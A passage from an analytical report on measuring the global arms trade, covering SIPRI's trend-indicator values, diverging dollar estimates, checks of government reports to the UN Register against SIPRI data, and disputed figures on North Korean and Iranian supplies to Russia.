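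Such an error would distort a country's share of world exports more than its trend over time, provided that the country exports a similar mix of weapons throughout. Suppose, as an extreme case, that SIPRI had overvalued every Russian weapon and that each deserved only 80 per cent of its current value. Russia's share of world exports in 2016–20 would drop from 21 to about 17.5 per cent, but its exports would still have fallen by 64 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25, because the correction would apply equally to both periods. If Russia had switched from overvalued aircraft to correctly valued tanks, the trend would be wrong as well.

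Perlo Freeman nevertheless considers SIPRI's measure the best quantitative measure of conventional arms transfers available. He argues that the unit costs of the American core systems give it an objective basis, even if particular values are open to debate. He thinks the poor quality of the financial data strengthens the case for measuring volume.

SIPRI's current description of its methods doesn't answer the main criticisms. It names the characteristics that researchers compare and gives a few worked examples, but it doesn't list the core weapons, give the weights or say who reviews the values. SIPRI gives priority to keeping the system consistent over time, which helps keep trends comparable but doesn't make the original valuations correct. Outsiders still have to take those valuations largely on trust.

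### Why estimates in money differ fourfold

Customs records give the dollar value of trade in most goods, but not of the arms trade. The standard international classification of goods has categories for arms and ammunition and for tanks and armoured vehicles, but it groups military aircraft, ships and electronics with civilian ones. In 2016 the United States recorded exports of $5.4 billion in the first category and $1.7 billion in the second, together a small part of its arms exports.

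Estimates of the total value of the global arms trade differ widely. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares reports for the US Congress, put worldwide deliveries at $46.2 billion in 2015, while the US State Department's *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers* put them at $192 billion. *Just how big is the international arms trade? (part 1)*, a short piece by Perlo Freeman for the World Peace Foundation, lists a similar gap for 2014, with $54.1 billion from the CRS and $188 billion from the State Department. The publisher IHS Jane's gave a total of $62.3 billion for 2016.

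Most of the gap comes from how the two bodies count US exports. The United States exports arms by two routes. Under Foreign Military Sales, the US government sells weapons to another government, and the Defense Department publishes detailed delivery figures. Under direct commercial sales, an American company sells to a foreign government under a State Department licence, and the published delivery figures are incomplete and erratic.

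CRS leaves out commercial sales because it considers the figures for them too unreliable, which makes its total too low. The State Department assumes that companies eventually deliver everything for which they hold a licence. But the licences also cover equipment and services for American forces stationed abroad, and companies often provide fewer services than a licence allows, so its total is much too high.

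The figures for other countries are also confusing. CRS put Italy's 2015 deliveries at $1.8 billion, while Italy's own figure in the European Union's annual report was $3.6 billion. CRS also gave $1.8 billion for Germany, which roughly matches the official figure for "weapons of war", a category that excludes most of Germany's military exports. Perlo Freeman thinks Jane's also underestimates some European exporters. None of the three organisations explains its sources well enough for an outsider to find the cause of these discrepancies.

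SIPRI also estimates the value of arms exports in dollars, without using the TIV. It adds up the export values that governments and official industry bodies publish. These can cover deliveries, orders or licences, so SIPRI chooses among them in a fixed order. For its 2020 total, it used the value of deliveries in 2020, or in 2019 if the 2020 figure was missing. If neither was available, it used the full value of orders in 2019, and if that was missing too, half the value of export licences in 2020. It doubled Canada's figure, which omits exports to the United States.

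Halving the value of licences is a rough correction. Among EU countries that publish both figures, Perlo-Freeman found that the long-term ratio of licences to deliveries ranged from about 1:1 in Sweden to about 10:1 in Hungary. After France changed its licensing system in 2015, the value of its licences rose to around €150 billion a year, mostly for sales that never took place.

SIPRI's method gave at least $94.5 billion for 2014, $112 billion for 2020 and $138 billion for 2022. SIPRI calls these minimum figures because some governments, including China's, publish no financial total. The increase is a poor measure of growth in the trade because it also reflects changes in prices, exchange rates and what each government published.

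Perlo Freeman built his own estimate country by country, as an average for 2012–16. The result was $88–105 billion a year, with a central figure of about $97 billion:

| Estimate | Year | Total | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | 2015 | $46.2 billion | Leaves out US direct commercial sales |
| Jane's | 2016 | $62.3 billion | Not published in full |
| Perlo Freeman | 2012–16, yearly average | $88–105 billion | National figures, with estimated deliveries where governments publish only orders or licences |
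| SIPRI | 2014 | At least $94.5 billion | National figures |
| State Department | 2015 | $192 billion | Treats all licensed US commercial sales as delivered |

Such totals can depend heavily on estimates, as they do for the United Kingdom, which publishes arms export orders and licences but not deliveries. To estimate British deliveries, Perlo Freeman studied American government sales and French exports, for which both orders and deliveries are public. He found that deliveries tracked a five-year average of orders about four years earlier. Around 90 per cent of the value of American orders was eventually delivered, compared with 78 per cent for France. He applied the American pattern to British orders, with an adjustment for the large Saudi contracts, whose annual "orders" are payments for work already done.

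His second method used SIPRI's register to see how long British weapons took to arrive. About 2 per cent of the TIV arrived in the year of the order, 12 per cent two years later and 9 per cent after more than ten years. The two methods gave very similar results, between $9.4 billion and $10.1 billion a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods start from the same British order figures and assume that a tenth of orders never arrive. He widened the range to $8.5–11 billion.

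His overall range also understates the uncertainty. He uses a single official figure for Russia, $15.1 billion, with no range, although the Russian government provides no breakdown that would let anyone check it. His total excludes services that American companies sell directly to foreign forces, and most military services from EU countries. Perlo Freeman very cautiously puts the missing services in the low tens of billions of dollars.

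### Testing American sales figures

The hardest part of his estimate was the American commercial sales, where he could check official figures against each other. The State Department reported $5.2 billion of these deliveries for 2009. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, found $13.3 billion in customs records for the same year, after excluding goods for American forces abroad.

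US Commerce Department data also show that the official figures must have missed some sales. The department reported $20.6 billion of military goods exported in 2014 by both routes together, but the official figures for the two routes added up to only $19.1 billion. The official total should have been larger, because it included services sold by the government, while the Commerce Department left out those services as well as satellites and communications equipment.

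Perlo-Freeman estimated the value of US commercial arms exports from the Commerce Department's export figures. He added an allowance for satellites and communications equipment, which those figures leave out, and subtracted the goods sold by the government. GAO estimates put the missing equipment at $3.8 billion a year and services at a third of government sales. For 2014, this gives 20.6 + 3.8 − 10.2, or about $14 billion, compared with the official figure of $3.9 billion. After varying the assumptions across several years, he settled on $10–15 billion a year, including $1 billion for sales to Canada that need no licence.

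Perlo Freeman also tested the government's figures against SIPRI's internal database, identifying the American deliveries that were, or probably were, commercial sales. Their volume fell by 16 per cent, from an average of 3,285 million TIV a year in 2005–09 to 2,768 million in 2012–16. According to the government's figures, commercial deliveries averaged only $4.5 billion a year in the later period, 61 per cent below the $11.5 billion that the GAO had found for the earlier one. He concluded that so steep a fall was implausible. This method compares trends rather than TIV levels with dollar values, but the result depends on whether he identified the commercial deliveries correctly.

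## What happens when the database is compared with government reports

SIPRI's transfer register and the UN Register both list weapons by supplier, recipient and number, so researchers can compare them without using prices or TIV. SIPRI's own researchers made all the comparisons described below, checking the governments' reports against data they had compiled themselves. They began with a full comparison for 1992, the UN Register's first year, and have since published comparisons of selected cases.

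### The first test, of data for 1992

Edward Laurance, Siemon Wezeman and Herbert Wulf made the first comparison in *Arms Watch*, SIPRI's book on the UN Register's first year. SIPRI's own register for 1992 had over 800 entries, while governments had reported only 192 separate transfers, counting a transfer once if both sides reported it.

Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers removed SIPRI's entries for things that governments had no reason to report:

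| Step | SIPRI entries left |
|---|---|
| Full register for 1992 | Over 800 |
| Without weapons outside the UN Register's seven categories | 418 |
| Without 78 deals for production under licence | 340 |
| Without 197 orders for which SIPRI recorded no delivery in 1992 | 143 |

The first step removed radars, transport aircraft, smaller ships and nearly all missiles. Fewer than 10 per cent of the missiles and launchers that SIPRI recorded as delivered in 1992 fitted the UN category, which excludes land-based air defence missiles and anything with a range below 25 km. The last step was necessary because SIPRI's register includes open orders, while governments report only deliveries.

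This reversed the first impression. Governments had reported 192 transfers, and SIPRI had 143 comparable ones. The numbers of weapons pointed both ways:

| Category, 1992 | Weapons in the UN Register | Weapons in SIPRI's register |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 1,733 | 1,964 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,625 | 618 |
| Large-calibre artillery | 1,676 | 564 |
| Combat aircraft | 270 | 447 |
| Attack helicopters | 40 | 63 |
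| Warships | 33 | 14 |
| Missiles and launchers | 67,838 | 1,590 |

The missile totals differ mostly because the UN category includes unguided rockets with a range of at least 25 km, which SIPRI doesn't count. Brazil alone reported sending 50,328 to Saudi Arabia. Without the Brazilian and German rockets, the UN total falls to 3,776. That figure probably still includes many rockets, because the United States reported 1,212 items for Bahrain and 1,164 for Turkey without describing them. The researchers were confident that Bahrain's were mostly rockets, since it needed no more than a handful of long-range guided missiles, but they couldn't tell whether Turkey's were.

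The two records can have similar totals but disagree on individual deals. SIPRI's total for tanks was 13 per cent higher than the governments' total, but of the 20 tank exports that governments declared, SIPRI's researchers marked two as the same or similar in their own register.

### Five classes of record

The researchers sorted the entries in the two registers into five classes:

1. SIPRI counts the weapon, but the UN Register does not. For example, the Netherlands imported six Buffel armoured recovery vehicles, which fall outside the UN definition of an armoured combat vehicle.
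2. Both registers list the same weapon in numbers within 10 per cent of each other. The United Kingdom, Brazil and SIPRI all recorded four L119 guns delivered to Brazil.
3. Both registers list the same deal, but the numbers differ by more than 10 per cent. The United States and Greece each reported 150 M-113 armoured personnel carriers for Greece, while SIPRI estimated that 50 had arrived and the rest were still on order.
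4. Only the UN Register lists the transfer. France reported 175 artillery pieces for Saudi Arabia, which no public source had disclosed.
5. Only SIPRI lists the transfer, although the weapon seems to belong in the UN Register. Switzerland delivered PC-9 trainer aircraft to Thailand, and neither government reported them.

The book describes perfect matches between SIPRI, the exporter and the importer as rare. An annex shows how rare agreement was even with the exporter alone. It lists every government entry with a code for how SIPRI's record compared. Counting the codes for the 159 exports that governments declared gives this result:

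| SIPRI's record of the declared export | Number of exports |
|---|---|
| Same or similar | 16 |
| Different number, model or delivery year, or counted as licensed production | 45 |
| Not in SIPRI's register for 1992, either as a delivery or as an order | 73 |
| Type of weapon that SIPRI does not count | 10 |
| Government's description too vague to check | 15 |

SIPRI's record fully supported only a tenth of the declared exports. It contained nothing on 46 per cent, although some of these gaps matter little. Five of the missing exports were obsolete British vehicles and guns for museums, which SIPRI leaves out on purpose, and SIPRI may have listed some of the others under an earlier year.

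Many of the differences were about dates, including those over the South Korean submarine and the Argentine Skyhawks. South Korea did not report the submarine as an import for 1992, and the researchers expected it to report it for 1993. If it did, its report and Germany's would not match in either year, even though both were honest. Neither Argentina nor its supplier had reported the Skyhawks, which SIPRI had recorded a year too early.

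A government can prevent this kind of confusion by reporting when the weapons arrived. Pakistan and China both reported the transfer of 97 tanks from China, and Pakistan added that 64 had arrived in 1992 and 33 at the beginning of 1993.

### Were governments cheating?

The researchers considered five explanations for transfers that appeared only in SIPRI's register: SIPRI had the wrong year, neither government had sent a report, SIPRI had recorded a transfer that never happened, the governments had decided that the weapon didn't belong in any UN category, or the governments were cheating by hiding the transfer.

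The researchers thought the fourth explanation, that governments had decided the weapons fell outside the reporting categories, was the most likely in most cases. Many of the weapons missing from government reports were trainer aircraft that can carry weapons, such as the Swiss PC-9s, Brazilian Tucanos for Colombia and Czechoslovak L-59s for Egypt. Governments could decide for themselves whether to count these as combat aircraft. The decision had some military importance, because Iraq, Guatemala and Myanmar had used Swiss trainers extensively as armed aircraft. Similarly, neither the United States nor the Philippines reported a delivery of light helicopters, although SIPRI's sources were certain the helicopters were armed.

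The book concludes that all the discrepancies could be explained without cheating, and that there was no evidence of it, though it says some governments may have stretched the definitions. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the innocent explanations are possible but have not been shown to be true.

SIPRI's register lists 40 F-6 fighters from China to Bangladesh, ordered and delivered in 1992. China reported 42 artillery pieces for Bangladesh that year but no aircraft, and Bangladesh did not report at all. This discrepancy is harder to attribute to loose definitions, because an F-6 is clearly a fighter. However, SIPRI marked the number as uncertain and may have had the wrong year, as it did with the Skyhawks. The chapter on discrepancies does not discuss the case.

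### Later comparisons

SIPRI's later publications mostly describe individual errors, many of them by large exporters. They omit the number of reports that agreed with SIPRI's data, so they can't provide an error rate. Their advantage over the 1992 test is that they usually cite the source of the contrary evidence.

The cases below come from SIPRI's 2015 review of reports for 2013 and 2014, Wezeman's paper on 2017, and surveys in SIPRI's 2023 and 2024 yearbooks. Both surveys are by Wezeman and Wezeman and are titled *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*.

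| Year | Transfer | Government reports | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | F-16 combat aircraft, United States to Egypt | 20 | 8 |
| 2014 | Typhoon combat aircraft, United Kingdom to Saudi Arabia | 8 | 11 |
| 2014 | P-8I patrol aircraft, United States to India | None | 5 |
| 2014 | F-16 combat aircraft, United States to Oman | None | 12 |
| 2017 | T-72B3 tanks, Russia to Belarus | None | At least 4 |
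| 2017 | MiG-29M combat aircraft, Russia to Egypt | None | Up to 15 |
| 2017 | Ka-52 attack helicopters, Russia to Egypt | None | Up to 15 |
| 2017 | AH-64E attack helicopters, United States to South Korea | None | 18 |
| 2017 | AH-64E attack helicopters, United States to Indonesia | None | 3 |
| 2020 | F-35 combat aircraft, United States to nine states | None | About 50 |
| 2021 | Frigate, South Korea to the Philippines | None | 1 |
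| 2022 | Combat aircraft, United States to all recipients | 44 | At least 61 |

The F-16s for Egypt are unusual because the United States reported too many. Egypt had ordered 20 and received eight in 2013, when Washington suspended most military aid to the country. The other 12 arrived in mid-2015. The United States reported all 20, possibly because someone entered the size of the order instead of the number delivered.

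The British government reported eight Typhoons, while the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said it had delivered 11. The government explained that it reports an annual average based on export licences valid for several years, not actual deliveries. To check that average against deliveries, an outsider would have to compare several years at once.

In its report for 2014, the United States included anti-ship missiles for India's P-8I aircraft but left out the five aircraft that would carry them. India also left out the aircraft, though it described its other imports in useful detail. As with the Russian tanks for Belarus, comparing the two governments' reports would not have revealed the omission.

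The deliveries that SIPRI found missing from the US declarations for 2013 and 2014 were all public already. US government bodies, such as the Pentagon and the State Department, or the manufacturers had disclosed them in other publications. Fleurant described the same problem in 2016, when she wrote that reports by the same government sometimes gave different figures.

Russia similarly left its deliveries to Egypt out of its report for 2017, although Russian media, the manufacturer and the president's office had all reported them. Egypt sent no report. The missing Russian and American deliveries came to as many as 36 attack helicopters, a large number compared with the 154 that exporters reported to the Register for that year.

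Comparisons since 2020 have found the same kinds of error. For 2021, Italy did not report five F-35s delivered to the Netherlands from its production line or two combat aircraft for Kuwait. The United Kingdom did not report importing seven military aircraft, but it listed most of them among its own holdings in the same submission, so a reader could have found the omission without SIPRI's database.

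Italy also reported exporting 11,448 armoured combat vehicles to the United States in 2021. Wezeman and Wezeman could not connect this number to any actual or planned American import. Italy's report of 918 vehicles for the Netherlands probably referred to a contract with deliveries planned for 2023–26.

Some reports contain too little detail to check. For 2017, Italy gave only the total number of weapons exported in each category and did not name the recipients. For 2021, the United Kingdom reported exporting more than 600 missiles without describing them in detail, and China and Russia did not name the models of any of their weapons. Mistakes are easier to find in detailed reports, so the number of errors that SIPRI has found in a country's reports is a poor guide to its government's honesty. The United States appears often in SIPRI's lists partly because so much other information about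 its exports is public.

### When governments knew more than SIPRI

Government reports have also revealed transfers that SIPRI had missed. For 1992, Bulgaria reported exporting 210 artillery pieces to Syria, and China reported exporting 106 to Iran. Romania reported exporting artillery and armoured vehicles to Moldova. These countries had previously kept such exports secret, and the UN Register was the first public record of the deliveries. Nine countries reported exports for 1992 although SIPRI had recorded none from them in the UN categories.

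The transfers SIPRI missed were mostly land weapons, which it acknowledged were difficult to track. Governments reported about three times as much artillery as SIPRI had found, but SIPRI's total for aircraft was well above the governments'. This suggests that the absence of a tank or artillery deal from SIPRI's database was a weaker reason to doubt a government's report than the absence of an aircraft deal.

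SIPRI also learned more about deals it already knew about. Governments often reported the number of weapons and the year they arrived, the details that open sources most often lack. The researchers expected the Register to lead to many corrections in SIPRI's data, including to earlier years once several years of reports were available.

Government reports have continued to provide new information. Those by Ukraine and Turkey for 2014 did so, and they seemed consistent with other sources. China's report for 2021 gave the numbers of armoured vehicles it had sent to several African countries, and Turkey's gave new details on vehicles for Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates.

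The two records can also be combined. Saudi Arabia, then one of the world's largest arms importers, did not report for 1992, so SIPRI's researchers compiled the missing import report from what exporters had declared. It included 483 armoured vehicles from Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, 175 French artillery pieces and 11 combat aircraft. The exporters' declarations couldn't show that the list was complete, but open sources indicated that Saudi Arabia had no other suppliers in the Register's categories that year. This method wouldn't have worked for a customer of North Korea, which did not report its exports.

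### When both records have the same source

SIPRI uses government reports to improve its database, and where it has copied a number from the UN Register, the match confirms nothing.

Copying can also hide a disagreement. If SIPRI changed its estimate of 50 M-113s for Greece to 150 because of the two governments' reports, a researcher who later compared the three records would find that they agreed and see no trace of the earlier estimate.

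The 1992 test largely avoided this problem because SIPRI published its register in its 1993 yearbook, before the UN released the governments' reports that autumn. Repeating the comparison with today's database would probably show more agreement between the two records, but part of the improvement would come from SIPRI's corrections and would not be evidence that the governments had reported accurately.

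Disagreements don't have this weakness. If SIPRI has seen a government's report and still gives a different figure, it must have some other reason, such as a different definition or evidence from elsewhere. For example, SIPRI's researchers had read the American report for 2022, which listed 44 combat aircraft, and still counted at least 17 more for Qatar, South Korea and India. SIPRI's database is therefore better at showing that a report is wrong than at confirming it.

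The problem is worst for secretive governments, whose reports outsiders would most like to see independently confirmed. When China is the only source for the number of vehicles it sent to an African country, SIPRI can either use China's number or make an estimate from little evidence.

The timing of publication partly solves this problem. SIPRI publishes its data for the previous year in March, and governments have until 31 May to send the UN their reports for that year. The first edition to cover a given year therefore generally contains few figures from that year's UN reports, while later editions may contain many. The first edition is better for an independent check, even though its numbers are less complete. Researchers need a saved copy of it, because SIPRI replaces the whole data set every year.

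Even the first edition isn't fully independent, since much of the public information about arms transfers comes from governments. SIPRI may learn about a delivery of aircraft from a Pentagon announcement and find the same delivery in the American report to the UN. The match helps to show that the officials compiling the report didn't forget the delivery, but if the government had announced a false number, both records would contain it. A photograph of the aircraft in the buyer's country or a report by a local journalist would be better evidence. Since SIPRI's register doesn't cite its sources, users can't tell which kind of evidence SIPRI had.

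SIPRI may also take an entry from the importer's report. Checking the exporter's report against that entry only compares the two governments' reports, which anyone could do with the UN's own data.

### What a discrepancy does and does not prove

A discrepancy shows that at least one record is wrong or that the two follow different rules. Differences over categories and dates are not the only innocent explanations to rule out.

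A report that seems to be missing may have been filed or published elsewhere. For 2017, Austria, Moldova, Monaco and Mongolia filed their reports in a database that the UN had discontinued, which is probably why the UN's annual report omitted them. Reports by Belarus, Greece and Italy were in the annual report but not in the online database. A researcher who checked only one source would have wrongly concluded that some of these countries had not reported.

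A report may also list more than the definitions require. According to *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (Wezeman, George and Wezeman, 2024), UNODA encourages officials who are unsure about a weapon to report it. The American reports for 2013 and 2014 listed two unarmed C-130J transport aircraft but left out about 30 other transports. Unarmed transports don't belong in the Register, so omitting the others was correct, and SIPRI could find no reason for including the two.

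The AH-64E helicopters for South Korea are a stronger case. South Korea had ordered 36, and the United States reported the first 18 for 2016, so it clearly considered them reportable. Officials in both countries spoke publicly about the delivery of the other 18 in 2017, but the American report omitted them. It's hard to explain that omission by a dispute over categories or doubts about whether the helicopters arrived, so the report was incomplete.

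Such evidence still doesn't show why a government left something out. SIPRI's researchers are more cautious about this than they were in 1993, when they found no sign of cheating. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, write that governments may omit information intentionally or unintentionally, but do not say which is more common.

Clerical failure is a more plausible explanation than concealment for most of the American omissions, because the government had published the information elsewhere and had little to gain by hiding it from the UN. The United States also missed the deadline to report for 2021 because of staffing problems.

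Repeated omission of the same weapon is more suspicious. As of 2015, the United Kingdom had not listed its Storm Shadow cruise missiles for Saudi Arabia in any report to the UN, although BAE Systems had openly reported deliveries and the missiles clearly belonged in the Register. The British government also withheld the number of missiles in its own forces from its report for 2017, citing national security. This suggests, but does not prove, a policy of not reporting missile numbers.

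The discrepancies that SIPRI has found are also a biased sample. SIPRI can prove an omission only if someone has published good evidence of the delivery, and governments that want to hide a transfer will try to prevent this. SIPRI is therefore much more likely to catch careless reporting than deliberate concealment, and the absence of proven cheating in these comparisons is only weak evidence that governments don't cheat.

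### Whether governments correct their reports

These comparisons include no case of a government amending its report after SIPRI pointed out an error. The United Kingdom did explain how it arrived at its Typhoon figure, but SIPRI does not say whether the government then replaced the figure with actual deliveries.

The UN did not set up the Register to correct states' reports. The government experts who wrote its procedures in 1992 made clear that UN staff would file and distribute the reports but not verify them. The early procedures also gave states no formal way to question one another's figures, so they had to raise any doubts through ordinary diplomacy.

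Public questions can at least draw attention to a missing report, although a late report fills a gap rather than correcting an error. In August 2024 Dennis Tan, a member of Singapore's parliament, asked why the UN's database had no reports from the country for 2022 and 2023. The foreign minister replied that Singapore had filed its reports for 2020 and 2021 in February 2023 and would send the next two in September 2024 (Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Singapore's Input for Reports to UN Register of Conventional Arms*, 2024). Officials in South East Asia told SIPRI that such delays arise because several agencies have to agree on a report and the UN's request usually arrives only about three months before the deadline.

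A later report is not necessarily more accurate. The United States submitted its report for 2020 in 2022, a year after SIPRI published its own data for 2020, and still omitted all of the roughly 50 F-35s.

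## What the database misses and who else covers it

SIPRI can show that a government left out a delivery only if its own researchers know about it. Its database excludes some weapons by rule. It records others incompletely because the parties hide them, or late because the evidence takes time to appear. Anyone checking a declaration against the database needs to know which of these reasons could explain a missing sale. A missing rifle sale is expected, because SIPRI never records rifles, but a missing large sale of combat aircraft is a reason to ask questions.

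### Weapons and services outside the rules

SIPRI leaves out small arms, ammunition and other equipment below its thresholds, as well as repair and other services, and transfers of technology. It excludes small arms partly because collecting even the little public information that exists would take more resources than it has, according to Pieter Wezeman's *International arms flows* (2018), a report for the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands.

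The exclusion of small arms matters most in wars fought mainly with light weapons. Sub-Saharan Africa had more states with active armed conflicts in 2019–23 than any other region, yet none of its states was among the 40 largest importers of major arms. Wezeman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of money and to the weapons used, which are often small arms. A low TIV is therefore poor evidence that few foreign weapons are reaching a war.

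A supplier can also keep an army fighting without adding anything to SIPRI's totals. SIPRI recorded transfers of major arms to the Syrian government in some detail until about 2013. By 2014 the government seemed to have stopped importing complete major weapons, and there was little public evidence about ammunition, small arms or spare parts, which it would have needed to keep using the weapons it had.

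SIPRI counts weapons built under a foreign licence but not transfers of technology or most components. This distinction is hard to apply to Russia's production of Shahed-136 drones, which Iran first supplied and Russia then began to build in an improved version. How much of Russia's output belongs in the database depends on how SIPRI classifies the arrangement between the two countries.

### Deliveries that are hard to see

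SIPRI tracks aircraft and ships best, partly because hobbyists photograph them, which is harder to do with missiles in crates. These hobbyists form networks that share images and correct one another's sightings, and Wezeman considers their information relatively reliable.

Missiles are also hard to count because suppliers and buyers often keep the numbers secret. SIPRI estimates that about 2,200 land-attack missiles with ranges of 250 to 999 km changed hands in 2004–13 and about the same number in 2014–23, while the number of states receiving them rose from 12 to 21. The number of recipients is more reliable because a photograph can show that a country has a missile but not how many it has.

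Light armoured vehicles pose a similar problem. The numbers of Chinese vehicles for African countries, for example, became known only through China's own report to the UN. Missiles and light vehicles have low TIVs, so errors in their numbers distort SIPRI's totals less than they distort its list of deals. Wezeman and colleagues note that even the thousands of armed drones and drone-like missiles delivered in 2014–23 made up a tiny share of the world total.

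Covert supply is even harder to track. For years the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, have displayed missiles that closely resemble Iranian designs, and navies have intercepted unflagged boats carrying weapons and missile parts. UN investigators found clear evidence that Iran supplied at least some major arms, but did not establish how many. SIPRI's figure that the Houthis received 9.1 per cent of Iran's arms exports in 2021–25 therefore depends on estimated quantities. Hamas and Hezbollah also used foreign major arms in 2023, but by the end of that year nobody had verified who supplied them.

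Some deliveries enter the record late. In 2023 the United States alleged that Russia was trying to acquire ballistic missiles from Iran. Iran denied supplying any, and no independent public evidence showed a delivery in 2022–23. Several sources, including unnamed Iranian officials, later suggested that deliveries began in January 2024.

### What SIPRI records of the war in Ukraine

Russia's wartime imports combine all of these problems. According to SIPRI, Russia received 0.4 per cent of the world's imports of major arms in 2021–25, less than half of Belarus's share. SIPRI's list of these imports includes Iranian missiles, including one-way drones, and North Korean guns and missiles. Iran accounted for 0.3 per cent of world exports, and 73 per cent of Iran's exports went to Russia. North Korea is not among the 25 largest exporters.

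North Korea may have supplied a large part of the shells that Russia fired. 38 North's *North Korea’s Lethal Aid to Russia* (2025) cites Western intelligence sources who put the share at half and a Ukrainian intelligence estimate of 60 per cent. SIPRI counts none of these shells, so a reader who had only its totals would greatly underestimate how much Russia's war effort depended on North Korea.

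Some of the best evidence on the other weapons comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which 11 UN member states set up. Euromaidan Press' *North Korea supplied Russia with 9 mn rounds of ammunition* reports over 100 ballistic missiles and over 200 heavy artillery pieces. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service estimated up to 600 artillery systems, according to PRM.ua's *Millions of Shells, Hundreds of Guns*. The figures for Iranian weapons below come from Wezeman and colleagues.

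| Weapons supplied to Russia | Estimated number | Does SIPRI count this type? |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean shells and unguided rockets | Millions | No |
| North Korean ballistic missiles | Over 100 | Yes |
| North Korean heavy artillery | Over 200, or up to 600 | Yes, from 100 mm calibre |
| Iranian Shahed-136 | Over 1,000 by the end of 2023 | Yes, as a missile |
| Iranian Mohajer-6 armed drones | At least a few by the end of 2023 | Yes |

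The two artillery figures differ by a factor of up to three, so SIPRI's rules are not the only source of error. Wezeman and colleagues wrote that by the end of 2023 there was clear evidence of North Korean supplies reaching Russia, but that their types and numbers remained unclear.

The Open Source Centre, a research group that worked with Reuters, tried to count the shells North Korea sent to Russia by following four Russian cargo ships in satellite images. It found that the ships made 64 voyages between North Korean and Russian ports from September 2023 to March 2025 and carried nearly 16,000 containers, according to Defense Mirror's *North Korea Supplied 50%-70% of Artillery Shells Used by Russia in Ukraine*.

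IStories' *Inside the Pipeline* (2026) explains how the group estimated the number of shells from images. For 23 voyages it had images only of the North Korean port of Rajin, so analysts compared the containers loaded onto each ship with those left on the pier. They checked the counts against 3D models of the ships, which could each carry 200 to 500 loaded containers. They then assumed that 60 per cent of the crates held 122 mm howitzer shells, 25 per cent held 152 mm shells and 15 per cent held 122 mm rockets.

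That mix came from Ukrainian sources, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The satellite images are good evidence of how many containers moved, but they don't show what was inside.

Other estimates are much higher:

| Estimate | Containers | Rounds | Rounds per container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Centre, to March 2025 | Nearly 16,000 | 4.2–5.8 million | About 260–360 |
| South Korea, to October 2024 | About 20,000 | About 9.4 million | About 470 |
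| South Korean military intelligence, later | About 28,000 | Over 12 million | About 430 |

The Open Source Centre's range comes from RBC-Ukraine, and the last row comes from Defence Blog's *North Korea sent Russia over 12 million artillery shells*. South Korea's first estimate includes only about a quarter more containers than the Open Source Centre's, although it covers a shorter period. Most of the difference in shell totals comes from assumptions about what the containers held. South Korea calculated how many 152 mm shells would fit if every container were full, so its figure is closer to the containers' capacity than to a count of shells sent.

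The monitoring team also gives a high figure, up to 9 million rounds in 2024 alone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *North Korea supplied Russia with 9 million shells and 100 ballistic missiles* (2025). The team's figure covers a wider range of ammunition, including rockets.

Russian trade data, a different kind of evidence, supports the lower estimate. The Washington Post obtained the data, which shows 74,000 tonnes of explosives moving from two ports. That could mean 1.6 million shells over six months, according to The Kyiv Independent's *New trade data reveals increased North Korean munitions transfers to Russia* (2024), or about 270,000 a month. The Open Source Centre's total works out to roughly 220,000 to 300,000 a month. But the conversion from tonnes implies about 46 kg per shell, and lighter shells would mean a higher number.

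Nobody could have made such estimates from the two governments' declarations. But the estimates differ by a factor of nearly three, so they could show that a declaration of no shells was false without showing whether a declaration of 5 million was accurate.

### A Russian challenge to SIPRI's figures

In March 2024 SIPRI reported that Russian arms exports had fallen by 53 per cent between 2014–18 and 2019–23. The number of countries buying from Russia had dropped from 31 to 12, according to Newsweek. Igor Korotchenko, who directs the Centre for Analysis of World Arms Trade (CAWAT) in Moscow, rejected the finding and called Western assessments part of an "information war".

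Military Africa's *SIPRI’s Russian Arms Export Data Questioned for Accuracy* (2024) gives his reasons. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia stopped publishing data on its export contracts or giving it to the UN. Buyers also wanted secrecy because CAATSA, a 2017 US law, exposed them to sanctions. In his view, SIPRI therefore saw fewer deliveries even though Russia was shipping as much as before. Defense Mirror's *Counter-trade, Undisclosed Deals May be Masking Russia’s Arms Export Numbers* (2024) adds that Russia increasingly accepted goods instead of money.

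Korotchenko also made his own estimate of $13.75 billion a year. He divided Russia's order book, about $55 billion according to official figures, by the four years he assumed contracts take to complete.

The argument from secrecy is partly right, since SIPRI warns that its figure for Algeria may be too low because of unverified reports of Russian deals. But if Russia's exports had stayed level, and SIPRI had seen all of them in 2014–18, it would have missed 53 per cent of the volume in 2019–23. Much of the missing volume would have to be aircraft, ships and other large weapons, which are the hardest to hide for years.

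The timing also fits poorly with secrecy as the explanation, because SIPRI's later findings, as reported by Ukrainian News, date the start of the decline to 2015, before CAATSA. Exports in 2020 and 2021 were already the lowest of the century up to then, largely because China and India had ordered less. China had less need to import because it was making more of its own weapons. Secrecy after 2017 may still have made the later part of the decline look larger than it was.

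The TIV of a delivery doesn't depend on how the buyer paid, so payment in goods is a weak objection to this figure, though it would distort an estimate in dollars. At most, barter makes a deal less likely to appear in the press.

A more basic flaw in the order book calculation is that the result depends on Korotchenko's assumption that contracts take four years. An order book stays stable when new orders equal deliveries, whether both are high or low. If Russia's new orders and deliveries had both halved, the book would still stand at $55 billion, but contracts would take eight years and deliveries would be about $6.9 billion a year. He also gives no figure for earlier years by the same method, so his estimate can't show whether exports fell. A dollar total may also include ammunition, spare parts and services, which SIPRI leaves out.

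The only contract Korotchenko names in Military Africa's account is India's order for S-400 air defence systems, which he treats as an exception to the secrecy. A list of deliveries that SIPRI had missed would have been much stronger evidence. The true fall may have been smaller than the 53 per cent SIPRI found, but the evidence for a large decline is much better than the evidence against it.

Britain's Ministry of Defence repeated the 53 per cent figure in an intelligence update, but this is not independent confirmation. Ukrinform's *UK intel says Russian arms exports have fallen over last decade* shows that the ministry was citing SIPRI.

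### Counting the trade in small arms

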